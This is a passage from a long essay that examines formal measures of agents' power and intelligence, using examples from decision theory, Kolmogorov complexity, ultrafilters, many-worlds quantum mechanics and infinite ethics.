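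A different problem, shown in the last row, is that the average includes the benefit of being in a convenient position. A cart stuck at halfway is never more than half a metre from its target, so its operator, who has no choice, scores as highly as an agent that can choose any point in the first 29 centimetres. To isolate the benefit of choice, we could take the loss at the agent's best fixed stopping point, chosen before it knows the target, and subtract its actual loss. The benefit is then 25 centimetres for the whole track, 12.5 for the first half, 0.005 for the first centimetre and 0 for any stuck cart.

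Even with smooth goals, we still have to choose how to label outcomes. If targets are evenly spread over distance and losses are measured in metres, the weak spring loses 0.35 on average and the strong spring loses 0.20. If we use launch speed for both targets and losses, the weak spring loses 0.18 and the strong spring loses 0.32, so the order reverses. But this choice is now about what people want, which we can investigate. If they use the cart to deliver parcels to doors along the track, distance is what matters, and records of past deliveries could show how the targets are distributed.

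### Choosing a set of human goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a related measure for a robot that is meant to increase people's power without guessing what they actually want. Instead of giving every state a reward, they treat a goal as a set of states in which someone would consider the goal achieved. If V(g) is the probability that a person achieves goal g when pursuing it, the person's power is

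W = log₂ [ the sum over all goals g of V(g)^ζ ]

Someone who can with certainty achieve any of k separate goals scores log₂ k bits, as with empowerment in a world without chance. The parameter ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable success counts for more. With ζ = 2, two certain goals contribute 2 to the sum, while four goals with a 50% chance each contribute 1 in total.

The probabilities allow for human mistakes. In one model, people choose the wrong option more often as the number of options grows. If β measures how accurately they choose, a person's power is greatest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options and falls if more are added. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options, and the person achieves each one about 53% of the time when trying.

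Heitzig and Potham require the set of goals to be broad enough that every possible course of events achieves at least one. They suggest dividing the possible end states into non-overlapping groups and making each group a goal. They advise against making each state a separate goal, because the score could then change merely because someone added detail to the model. Suppose a person can place the cart in any of ten cells, which gives a score of 3.32 bits. We then split each state in two by recording whether it is raining, which has a 50% chance. The person now has 20 goals, each achievable with 50% probability, and with ζ = 2 the score falls to 2.32 bits. If the goals are still "cart in cell 1", "cart in cell 2" and so on, the score doesn't change.

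On the continuous track, using single points as goals would work even worse. An accurate launcher could achieve infinitely many goals, so the score would be infinite. If a draught spread the stopping points continuously, every goal would have probability 0, and the score would be minus infinity. Using groups of points avoids both results, but someone has to choose the boundaries between groups. As with Ian Carter's grid, the score depends on whether those boundaries are evenly spaced in distance or in speed.

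*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the same formula from axioms, except that V(g) becomes a discounted probability. One axiom requires that adding an unachievable goal leaves power unchanged. Another requires the scores to add up when two parts of the world don't affect each other and each goal combines one goal from each part. For example, two separate carts with ten cells each have 100 combined goals and a score of 6.64 bits, twice the 3.32 bits for one cart. The derivation assumes finitely many states and a process that never returns to an earlier state.

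The later paper requires only that every state belongs to some goal. Goals can therefore overlap, which can make the score trivial. A cart stuck at the start scores 0 if the goals are the two halves of the track. If we add "within 25 centimetres of the start", "within 12.5 centimetres of the start" and so on without end, the stuck cart achieves every added goal and scores infinitely many bits. Requiring goals not to overlap prevents this. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals and the model's level of detail could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets.

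In the 2025 experiment, the goals were easy to choose because the world was a small grid and every open cell was a possible goal. A simulated person stood behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it didn't know which cell the person wanted to reach.

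## Average success over all computable environments

The averages over goals in the last section assume that we know how the world responds to each action, but a real agent often has to learn this. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed averaging an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. They offered this as a definition of machine intelligence, which *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", but the description also fits one ordinary idea of power.

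The score measures how well an agent's policy would do across the situations it could meet, and leaves out any wealth, office or equipment the agent happens to have. If we treat the cart's spring as part of the environment, for example, an operator with a weak spring gets the same score as an equally skilled operator with a strong one.

### Environments that include a task

At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good learner notices and changes its guess. Each environment's rewards define the agent's goal, so averaging over environments also averages over goals.

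Legg and Hutter require that the rewards in an environment never add up to more than 1. The value V of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward, so V is between 0 and 1. They also require that a program could calculate the probabilities of the environment's responses. Without this condition, there would be too many environments to list, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn.

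We can arrange the computable environments in an infinite list but, as in the fair infinite lottery, we can't give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests often rely on it too. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next.

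### Kolmogorov complexity and the formula

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a fixed table of rules and has unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given the right program. To define Kolmogorov complexity, we choose one universal machine as the reference machine. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print a description of the object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the full list can print the results of a trillion random coin tosses.

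The score of a policy π is

universal intelligence of π = the sum over all computable environments μ of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts 1/1024 as much as one that takes 20.

The sum is finite because Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another program. If instead every string of bits described a different environment, the 2ᴸ strings of length L, each with weight 2⁻ᴸ, would contribute a total weight of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. To see why the restriction prevents this, suppose we generate bits by tossing a coin. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ. They can't begin with two different programs, so the chances for all programs add up to at most 1. Since no value exceeds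 1 either, every policy scores between 0 and 1.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue plays one complex game superbly but scores low because it would fail in very simple environments. A basic learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation does better. It still misses the pattern in an environment that gives rewards only when the agent switches between two buttons, because it doesn't take its last action into account. A learner with a slightly longer memory gets those rewards. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the same weights, gets the highest possible score.

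No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate exact scores in general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats the measure as a formal definition of machine intelligence and names this incomputability as the main difficulty. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical way to estimate the scores in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. One method Legg and Hutter suggested is to generate programs at random, test the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weight the results by program length.

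The weights are a bigger problem for a definition of power. Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the finitely many that don't. Any weights with a finite total must place almost all of that total on some finite part of the list, as we saw with the endless track.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones, and they point out that people mean very different things by "simple". The need for unequal weights doesn't answer their objection, because many other unequal weights would also give a finite sum.

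### Scores that depend on the reference machine

Complexity depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The invariance theorem limits this difference. If it takes q bits to make a second machine imitate the first, an object's complexity is at most q bits greater on the second than on the first. The choice of machine therefore matters fairly little for some purposes. For example, when we use simplicity weights to predict a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the limit on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

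The choice can matter much more for agents that act. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the fact that universal weights only have to be computable in a loose sense, be positive for every environment and add up to at most 1. We can therefore take any such weights, shrink them all to 1% of their size, and give the remaining 99% to any one environment. The new weights still meet the requirements, and some universal machine produces them.

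Suppose the agent has two buttons, left and right, and the favoured environment rewards only the policy "always press left". It gives a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, but nothing more once the agent has pressed right. The second column below gives made-up scores under ordinary weights. The last column is 0.99 times the agent's value in the favoured environment plus 0.01 times its ordinary score.

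| Agent | Ordinary score | Value in the favoured environment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 0.2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Good learner that first tries right at step 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Presses buttons at random | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Good learner that tries right at step 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.01 |

The agent that ignores everything it observes now ranks first, and a good learner ranks last because it pressed the wrong button first. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a program can carry out, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which its score is as close as we like to the highest possible on that machine. They also prove that for any version of AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores near 0 while other policies score near 1. Some weights also leave a gap in the middle of the scale. If 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where the first action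 leads either to full reward forever or to none, no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

An agent that used the weights in the table as its own beliefs could recover. If it pressed left and received no reward, it would know that it wasn't in the favoured environment. Leike and Hutter also construct a "dogmatic" prior that prevents this. As long as the agent follows the favoured policy, the environment responds just as the ordinary weighted mixture of environments would, but if the agent departs from the policy, it receives zero reward forever. While it follows the policy, it can never observe evidence against this penalty, so AIXI keeps following the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets one bit in three right, although random guessing would get half of them right.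 *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that a bad choice of prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps m, another machine gives every policy the same score. Each of its programs begins with m extra bits, which specify the steps at which the two buttons swap their effects. All lists of swaps have equal weight, so at every step each button is equally likely to have either effect, whatever happened before, and no policy can do better than another. Universal intelligence is therefore open to both kinds of triviality, since one choice of machine gives all agents the same score and other choices can put almost any agent we like at the top.

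### No policy is worse everywhere

One way to compare policies without weighting the environments is to rank one policy above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy ranks above it. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

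To see why, suppose a policy B ranks above a policy A. The two must act differently after some history that both could reach. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives full reward forever if the agent takes A's next action and none otherwise. A program for this environment only has to store a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if A is not. A does better than B there, which contradicts the assumption. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

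Comparing option sets by inclusion left many pairs of agents unranked, but it could at least rank a long reach above a short one. Comparing agents environment by environment ranks no pair at all. This also limits a two-step proposal for judging decisions by Dominitz and Manski. In their proposal, a sensible decision maker first discards any action that another action beats or equals in every possible state of the world, then makes a reasonable choice among the rest. Dominitz and Manski think no single rule is best for that choice. If the possible states are all the computable environments and the actions are policies, the first step discards nothing.

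### What the replies achieve for two particular agents

One reply is that the machines in these proofs are contrived and we should use a natural one, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. If everyone agrees on a machine, any two agents have a definite order, but Legg and Hutter acknowledged from the start that changing the reference machine can change which agent scores higher. They expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents if we choose between simple machines, and they said the order of their example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

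Markus Müller tried to derive a natural choice of machine from the length of the program each machine needs to imitate each of the others. He looked for a stable set of probabilities for the machines, but none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a trusted reference machine, and be imitated by it, using few extra bits. Leike and Hutter reply that we would then have to choose the trusted machine. The test might not exclude their examples either. The machine that puts 99% of the weight on one environment can imitate the ordinary machine with about 7 extra bits, since 2⁻⁷ is just under 1%. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends largely on the length of the favoured policy's description, and "always press left" has a short description.

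Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the choice, because the average still depends on how much weight each machine gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that, for sequence prediction, such averages form exactly the same class as the predictions of single universal machines. Young's method lets data change the weights, and its average excess error approaches 0 as it processes more sequences from the same source. If a similar method worked for environments, a long record of the tasks that agents actually face could settle the comparison. The score would then measure success in the kinds of environment on record instead of in all possible ones.

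Another reply is that the weights on two machines never differ by more than a constant factor. Suppose each machine can imitate the other with 10 extra bits of code, so that no weight changes by a factor of more than 1,024. Suppose also that agent A scores higher than agent B on the first machine. We add up A's weighted advantage there in the environments where A does better, and B's in the environments where B does better. The limit on the weights guarantees that A stays ahead on the second machine only if A's total is more than 1,024², or about a million, times B's. If the machines need more bits to imitate each other, the necessary lead is larger.

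According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), work in this part of mathematics usually accepts only conclusions that hold for every universal machine, and the paper's own theory of prediction follows the same rule. Under this rule, we could not rank agents. If two policies ever act differently after a history that both could reach, we can construct one environment that rewards the first and punishes the second, and another that does the reverse. We can then make either policy score higher by putting 99% of the weight on the environment that favors it.

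Restricting the class of environments achieves more, but only if we exclude traps, which are situations the agent can never escape. The environment in the Pareto proof is very simple, so every policy would still be Pareto optimal in a class of simple environments that includes traps. Leike and Hutter give one class that avoids this problem, Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get back to any state. If the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes and maximises expected reward under any positive weights, its performance approaches the best possible in every environment in the class.

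This can rank two particular agents in a way that doesn't depend on the machine. In every environment in the class, a learner that approaches the best possible performance does at least as well in the long run as an agent that always presses left, and in some it does better. But two such learners tie, even if one takes a thousand times as long. If we count early rewards to separate them, the ranking depends on the weights again. The class also leaves out many real situations, such as those where a person can die or a cart can break.

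Instead of excluding traps, we could ask whether an agent's average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets this standard in every computable environment, whatever the machine, but AIXI does not. The standard is only pass or fail, and an agent can meet it by jumping into a trap where nothing it does matters, because no agent could do better from there. BayesExp also has to explore actions that it expects to turn out very badly.

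### Letting environments vote

Alexander compares two agents without adding up rewards. He treats each environment in an endless list as a voter that votes for whichever agent earns more there, or for a tie. We then need a rule that says which sets of environments are large enough to decide the result. An ultrafilter is a collection of such winning sets that meets four conditions:

- The empty set isn't a winning set.
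- Any set that contains a winning set is also a winning set.
- The environments that two winning sets have in common form a winning set.
- For every set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning set.

Agent A ranks above agent B if the environments where A earns more form a winning set. For any two agents, either one ranks above the other or they tie. The ranking is also transitive. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C wherever the two sets overlap, and this overlap is a winning set by the third condition.

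In some ultrafilters, a single environment decides everything, which makes them useless. An ultrafilter is called free if no single environment is a winning set. Arrow's impossibility theorem says that with finitely many voters, any voting rule that meets certain reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that with infinitely many voters, a free ultrafilter gives a rule that meets these conditions without a dictator. A free ultrafilter is, in effect, a finitely additive probability of de Finetti's kind that assigns every set either 0 or 1. No finite set of environments can win, so the few simplest ones no longer determine the result.

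An agent also gets the same vote from an environment whether it earns 10,000 more than its rival or 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by noting that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment, so the size of the margin means little.

The arbitrary choice is now which ultrafilter to use. Suppose A earns more in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one. One of these two sets has to be a winning set, but the four conditions don't determine which. The axiom of choice implies that free ultrafilters exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can explicitly construct one. So we know that a complete ranking exists, but we can't find out whether it puts A or B higher.

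Every free ultrafilter gives the same ranking when one agent wins in all but finitely many environments. This never happens if the list contains every computable environment and the agents ever behave differently. The environment from the Pareto proof has infinitely many variants, for example with different later observations, so each agent wins in infinitely many environments. Any infinite set is a winning set under some free ultrafilter, so some free ultrafilters rank A first and others rank B first, as also happens with different reference machines. Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters can give different rankings and suggests that they may measure different types of intelligence.

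Under all-or-nothing votes, an agent that combines two specialists also gets credit for only one of their skills. Suppose A succeeds in environments where the first observation is an even number, and B succeeds in those where it is odd. An agent that copies A after an even number and B after an odd one succeeds in both kinds of environment. But only one of the two kinds forms a winning set. The combined agent ties with A if that is the even kind and with B if it is the odd kind.

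### Ranking agents by the opponents they defeat

The measure Bill Hibbard proposed in 2011 uses a single game against infinitely many opponents. In each round, a predictor and an evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor tries to match the evader, and the evader tries to avoid a match. The predictor defeats the evader if it matches in every round from some point on. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) explains that the measure sorts evaders by how quickly their running time grows as the game gets longer.

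As a simplified example, suppose level 1 contains every evader whose running time in round n eventually stays below n steps. The limit is n² steps for level 2, n³ for level 3, and so on. A predictor's score is the highest level at which it defeats every evader. A level can contain infinitely many evaders, but we don't have to weight them, because the predictor must defeat them all.

Predictors can reach any level. One strategy works through a list of all programs, adding one each round and simulating each for a limited time. It finds the first program that fits everything the evader has done so far and predicts that program's next move. Each wrong candidate can cause only one mistake, because that mistake rules it out. Only finitely many candidates come before the evader's own program, so the predictor makes finitely many mistakes against any evader that runs within the time limit. More computing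 time therefore lets a predictor defeat more evaders.

Hibbard's original levels come from a particular list of the primitive recursive functions, a choice that Alexander and Hibbard call somewhat arbitrary. If we used only the levels n², n⁴, n⁶ and so on, a predictor that scored 2 in the example above would tie with one that scored 3. But a new scale can reverse the order of two predictors only if it contains a function that keeps overtaking, and being overtaken by, a function in the old one. Otherwise the levels of the two scales fit inside one another. The measure is therefore less sensitive to its arbitrary choice than universal intelligence is to its own. Some ways of describing growth offer no single best level and only sort predictors into overlapping classes.

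Hibbard's original scale still produces ties at the top. Some computable functions grow faster than every primitive recursive function. A predictor that uses one of them as its time limit defeats every evader at every level, so it scores infinity. Predictors with more time also score infinity, although they can defeat evaders outside those levels that the first predictor can't.

A predictor that loses to a single fast evader gets a low score even if it defeats every slower one, much as one unlikely accident removed all control in a Cartesian frame. The score also doesn't reflect how long a predictor takes to learn, because a million early mistakes count the same as none.

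No program can calculate the score for every predictor. Suppose one predictor always chooses 1, and a second does the same but switches to copying a much stronger predictor if a given program stops. The second scores higher if and only if the program eventually stops, and no general method can determine whether a program will stop.

Alexander and Hibbard suggest measuring a general AI system by telling it to play the game as a predictor. They concede that a system might predict poorly but be very intelligent in other ways, or the reverse, and that we could just as well rate it by its chess results. A high score also doesn't show that the system could get a cart to the end of a track, because the only outcome a predictor can bring about in the game is a match.

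## Influence in an infinite universe or among infinitely many branches

The definitions so far compare what an agent does with alternatives that might have happened. On some views in philosophy and physics, those alternatives do happen, in other worlds, in other branches of the universe or in distant places much like ours. If so, every possible rescue succeeds somewhere and fails somewhere else, whatever anyone does here. It can therefore seem that no act changes the total amount of good or harm, and that no agent has any power over it.

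### Possible worlds that all exist

*On the Plurality of Worlds* (Lewis 1986) defends modal realism, the view that every way a world could be is the way some world is, and that all these worlds are as real as ours. No world can affect another. Nobody lives in more than one world, but you have counterparts, people in other worlds who are very much like you. On this view, "you could have saved the child" is true because in some other world a counterpart of yours saves a child like this one.

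Robert Adams asked in 1974 what would be wrong with bringing about an evil if it will happen in another world anyway. Lewis replied that wanting to live is a wish about yourself, not a wish that someone like you live somewhere. He argued that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, because it could not have been, but that your choice "still matters to you" (quoted in sordavie, 2004, *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*).

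Lewis thought that moral aims are "egocentric" too. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that Lewis used the word broadly, to cover concern for one's family, one's country or everyone on the planet. For someone who thinks of morality in terms of loyalty, honour and virtue, as Lewis did, evils in other worlds are irrelevant. Lewis conceded that the reply doesn't help a utilitarian who cares only about the total good across all worlds, because nothing can change that total.

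Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, thinks the reply doesn't need to be egocentric. On the account of obligation he uses, you should save the child if some world open to you in which you save her is better than any in which you don't. This comparison gives the same result whatever kind of thing possible worlds are. "If you don't save her, a counterpart will" means only "if you don't save her, you could have", and the fact that you could have saved her is why failing to do so would be wrong.

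Cresswell's point also helps with sordavie's objection. Lewis explained causation partly by what happens in similar worlds, so an agent who wants to cause good seems to care about other worlds after all. But for Lewis, asking what happens in similar worlds is just a way of asking what the agent's own act would do in this world.

Mark Heller illustrates the worry with a case in which two children are drowning on different planets. Roz can save one and Lisa the other, but linked electrons in their brains guarantee that exactly one of the women will choose to save a child. Heller doubts that Roz has a clear obligation to save hers, and thinks modal realism puts everyone in her position. Cresswell replies that the two planets belong to one world, and that the link between the women might not have existed. Other worlds add no such extra fact to ours. Cresswell admits that Lewis may struggle to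 explain how other worlds differ from disconnected parts of our own. Without that difference, Heller's comparison would hold.

*Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (2022) argues that your act does make a difference if Lewis was right about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box, which contains a thousand dollars. Lewis would take both, because the choice can't affect what is already in the closed box. Likewise, your choice can't affect what a counterpart does, and whatever she does, one more child survives if you save yours. But this reasoning holds her act fixed while yours varies, and on Lewis's view the whole system of worlds could not have differed in that way.

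Modal realism doesn't change most definitions of power. An agent with a strong spring has a counterpart who uses the same spring to send the cart to the far end of the track, while an agent with a weak spring does not. The two agents therefore have different options, even though a cart stops at each point on the track in some world. Only a measure of influence over all the worlds together gives both agents 0.

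### Branches and their weights

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, also holds that many outcomes happen. It describes the universe by a wave function that changes according to a deterministic equation. When someone measures a quantum system with two possible results, the wave function develops two parts, or branches, and each result occurs in one of them. Each branch has an amplitude, whose squared size is the branch's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Under the Born rule, standard quantum mechanics uses these weights as the probabilities of the results.

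Suppose the cart's launcher measures the spin of an electron and sends the cart to the far half of the track if the result is "up" and to the near half if it is "down". If θ is the angle between the measuring device and the electron's initial spin, the weight of "up" is cos²(θ/2). At 90 degrees, each result has a weight of 0.5. If the operator turns the device to about 37 degrees, the weights become 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down".

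Both results still happen, and in one branch the operator still sees the cart stop in the near half. But she has moved 0.4 of the total weight from one kind of branch to the other. Modal realism has no equivalent, because its worlds carry no weights that an act could shift.

Counting branches would miss the change, because if we count one branch for each result, there is one of each at either angle. There is also no agreed number of branches. Branches separate through decoherence, a process in which contact with the surroundings stops different parts of the wave function from interfering with one another. In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, Saunders describes branching as extremely rapid and present everywhere, even in an idle apparatus, because molecules move in minutely different ways. On the standard view, which he challenges, decoherence is too approximate for branches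 to have sharp boundaries, so "branch number makes no physical sense".

Suppose that on one way of drawing the boundaries, the far-half branch soon splits into a thousand branches and the near-half branch into ten. The far half then has 99% of the branches, but drawing the boundaries more finely on the near side could reverse the proportion. The weight of the far half stays at 0.9 throughout, because the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the branch they came from. Branch weight is therefore a measure that comes from the physics, and it doesn't depend on whether we describe the cart by speed or by distance.

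### Why weight should matter

A person in a branch of weight 0.1 feels just as much pain as a person in a branch of weight 0.9. If both exist, it isn't obvious why an agent should care nine times as much about the second. In a theory where only one of the two outcomes happens, 0.9 is the probability that it's the second. Here both outcomes are certain, so the agent would need some other reason to care about the weights.

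The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent has to treat weights as if they were probabilities, and the philosopher David Wallace developed the argument. In outline, suppose the operator wins a prize in one of two branches of equal weight. Apart from the labels "up" and "down", the situation is the same whichever branch has the prize, so she should be indifferent to which branch has it.

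Suppose the prize is in a branch of weight 0.9, and the other branch has weight 0.1. A further quantum process could split the first branch into nine branches of weight 0.1, each with the prize. If she doesn't mind this splitting, the original choice is as good as one with ten branches of equal weight, nine of which contain the prize. By the earlier reasoning, she should treat those ten alike, so the first branch counts nine times as much as the second. The argument extends to other weights by using more branches and closer approximations.

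The argument depends on her being indifferent to the split, but someone who thinks that nine happy winners are better than one will care about it a great deal. The usual answer is that she can't coherently care about the number of winners, because there is no definite number of branches.

Critics also find the order of explanation odd. The forum post *Problems of the Deutsch-Wallace version of Many Worlds* observes that people normally derive rational behaviour from expected utility. Expected utility already uses probabilities, so deriving probabilities from rational preference seems backwards. The argument isn't circular, though, if the conditions on rational preference are plausible without any mention of probability, so the dispute is about those conditions.

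Some philosophers would rather fix branch counting than abandon it. In *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, Saunders uses decoherence theory to define ratios of branch numbers that agree with the Born rule. A count can match the weights if every piece has the same weight, since a 90/10 split then contains nine pieces of one kind for each piece of the other. Saunders holds that his ratios don't depend on any convention, though the method looks like Carter's grid, with the measure built into the spacing.

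In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja defends a counting rule that disagrees with the Born rule, and responds to the objection that counting is incoherent because the number of branches is vague. If branches should count equally whatever their weight, turning the device from 90 to 37 degrees might not increase the operator's power at all. If the Deutsch–Wallace argument works, turning the device increases her power exactly as much as it would in a world where only one outcome occurs and success has a 90% chance.

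### A thousand people among infinitely many

The same worry arises without extra worlds or branches if our own universe contains infinitely many people. Suppose each of them has a welfare of 1, and an agent raises a thousand of them to 2. Total welfare is infinite both before and after, so an agent who can make only a finite difference has no effect on the total. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this problem infinitarian paralysis, because anyone who tries to maximise the total would have to regard all such acts as equally good. He thought that theories which add up everyone's welfare fail unless they can solve it.

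Averaging doesn't help, because the limit is the same before and after the agent acts. If we list the thousand people at 2 first, the average over the first n people is (n + 1000)/n for n ≥ 1,000, which approaches 1 as n grows. The proportion of people at 2 approaches 0, because every finite set has natural density 0.

In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith suggests that someone who wants to keep adding up welfare should look at how much an act adds rather than at the total ("Size of drop, not size of bucket"). To do this, we subtract each person's old welfare from their new welfare and add up the differences. If an act raises the welfare of a thousand people by 1 each and leaves everyone else's unchanged, the sum is 1,000. An agent who can help only ten people by 1 each scores 10.

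The table compares several acts in a population that starts at 1. Its last column gives the lead each act produces among the first n people when n is large.

| Act | Change in long-run average | Sum of differences | Lead among the first n people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise ten people by 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Raise a thousand people by 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Raise every tenth person by 1 | 0.1 | infinite | about n/10 |
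| Raise everyone by 1 | 1 | infinite | n |

Averages separate the last two acts but not the first two, and sums of differences do the reverse. The growing lead separates all four, but it requires us to put people in an order.

If we add differences, it also matters who has which welfare level, even when the overall pattern stays the same. Suppose every fourth person has a good life worth 1 and the rest have lives worth 0. An act then gives good lives to enough others that every second person has one. Nobody loses and infinitely many people gain, so the world seems better. But both worlds have infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so we can pair the people in one world one to one with people in the other who have the same welfare. This suggests that the worlds are equally good. Carlsmith reports that most people who face this conflict give up the idea that such a pairing makes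 worlds equally good.

The conflict can affect finite acts too. If infinitely many people are at 1 and infinitely many are at 2, raising a thousand people from 1 to 2 does not change the overall pattern. An agent who does this scores 1,000 if we add up each person's change, but 0 if we compare only the patterns.

When an act changes who exists, there may be no one whose welfare we can compare with and without the act. Suppose there is one person for every whole number, positive or negative, and each person's welfare level equals their number. An agent could replace them with different people with the same range of welfare levels. If we pair each old person with the new person at the same level, the differences in welfare add up to 0. If we pair each old person with the new person one level higher, the agent has done infinitely much good, and if one level lower, infinitely much harm.

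### When infinitely many gain and infinitely many lose

Suppose an act makes infinitely many people better off by 2 and infinitely many worse off by 1. The sum of the differences now depends on the order in which we add them:

- One gain followed by one loss, repeated forever, gives running totals that grow towards infinity.
- One gain followed by two losses gives running totals of 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and so on, which never settle.
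- One gain followed by three losses gives running totals that fall towards minus infinity.

All three orders eventually include every person once. The total can also depend on the order when the differences shrink toward zero. If the differences are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, they add up to about 0.69 in that order. Taking two losses after each gain gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total we choose. The order matters only for acts whose gains and losses each have an infinite total.

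Bostrom tried to give such sums definite values using infinite numbers, much like the infinitesimal probabilities in the first section. An act that helps a thousand people then increases an infinite total by exactly 1,000. But the results depend on the choice of ultrafilter, which determines which infinite sets of positions count, as with Alexander's voting environments. If the welfare levels in a world are 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …, the running totals repeat 1, −1, 0. Depending on the ultrafilter, this world is better than, worse than or equal to an empty one.

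Another reply is that an infinite sum has no meaning until we specify how finite sums approach it. djbinder, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, suggests assuming a small chance that the universe ends at each step, adding up the expected welfare, and then letting that chance shrink to 0. For the list above, the total approaches 0.

The answer can change when infinitely many people move along the list, even if each moves only a limited distance, although the commenter claims otherwise. For example, if the second and third people in each group of three swap places, nobody moves more than one step, but the list becomes 1, 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, … and the result approaches 1.

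### Expanding regions of space and time

Places have a natural order that people lack, because to get from one place to another you pass through those in between. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan used this order in 1997 to compare infinite worlds that contain the same locations. Imagine a region that starts at one location and grows evenly in all directions. One world is better than another if, wherever the region starts, the total value inside it eventually stays ahead of the other world's by more than some fixed amount. Philosophers call this approach expansionism.

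The agent who helps a thousand people passes because, once the region includes all of them, the world with the agent's help stays ahead by 1,000. Expansionism also settles some cases with infinite gains and losses. If people who gain 2 alternate with people who lose 1 along an endless road, the net gain within any growing stretch of road eventually gets larger and larger. But if two people lose 1 for each person who gains 2, the total within the stretch keeps rising and falling, and neither outcome counts as better.

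Sometimes the starting point matters. Suppose one house on the road gains 100, every house to its right gains 1 and every house to its left loses 1. A stretch centred on the house that gains 100 always has a net gain of 100. If we centre the stretch m houses to the left, the net effect settles at 100 − 2m as the stretch grows, which is negative when m is more than 50. Expansionism requires the same result from every starting point, so it doesn't determine whether the act helps.

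Adding up value over a growing region of space can also give an agent credit for changes that help no one. In Carlsmith's example, an endless line of planets each contains a utopia, and an agent pulls them all an inch closer together. As the region grows, it contains increasingly more utopias than it would have without the change, and the difference eventually exceeds any finite loss. The agent could therefore add a vast but finite number of miserable worlds and still count as improving things, even though nobody on the original planets noticed a change.

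Comparing outcomes person by person can also give the opposite ranking from comparing them time by time. Suppose an endless series of people live in a room, one after another. Either each lives for 100 happy years, or each lives for 1,000 slightly less happy years that make a better life overall. Every person is better off with the longer life, but at any given time, whoever is in the room is happier if lives are short. Expansionism goes by times and so favors the short lives, while Carlsmith thinks people matter more.

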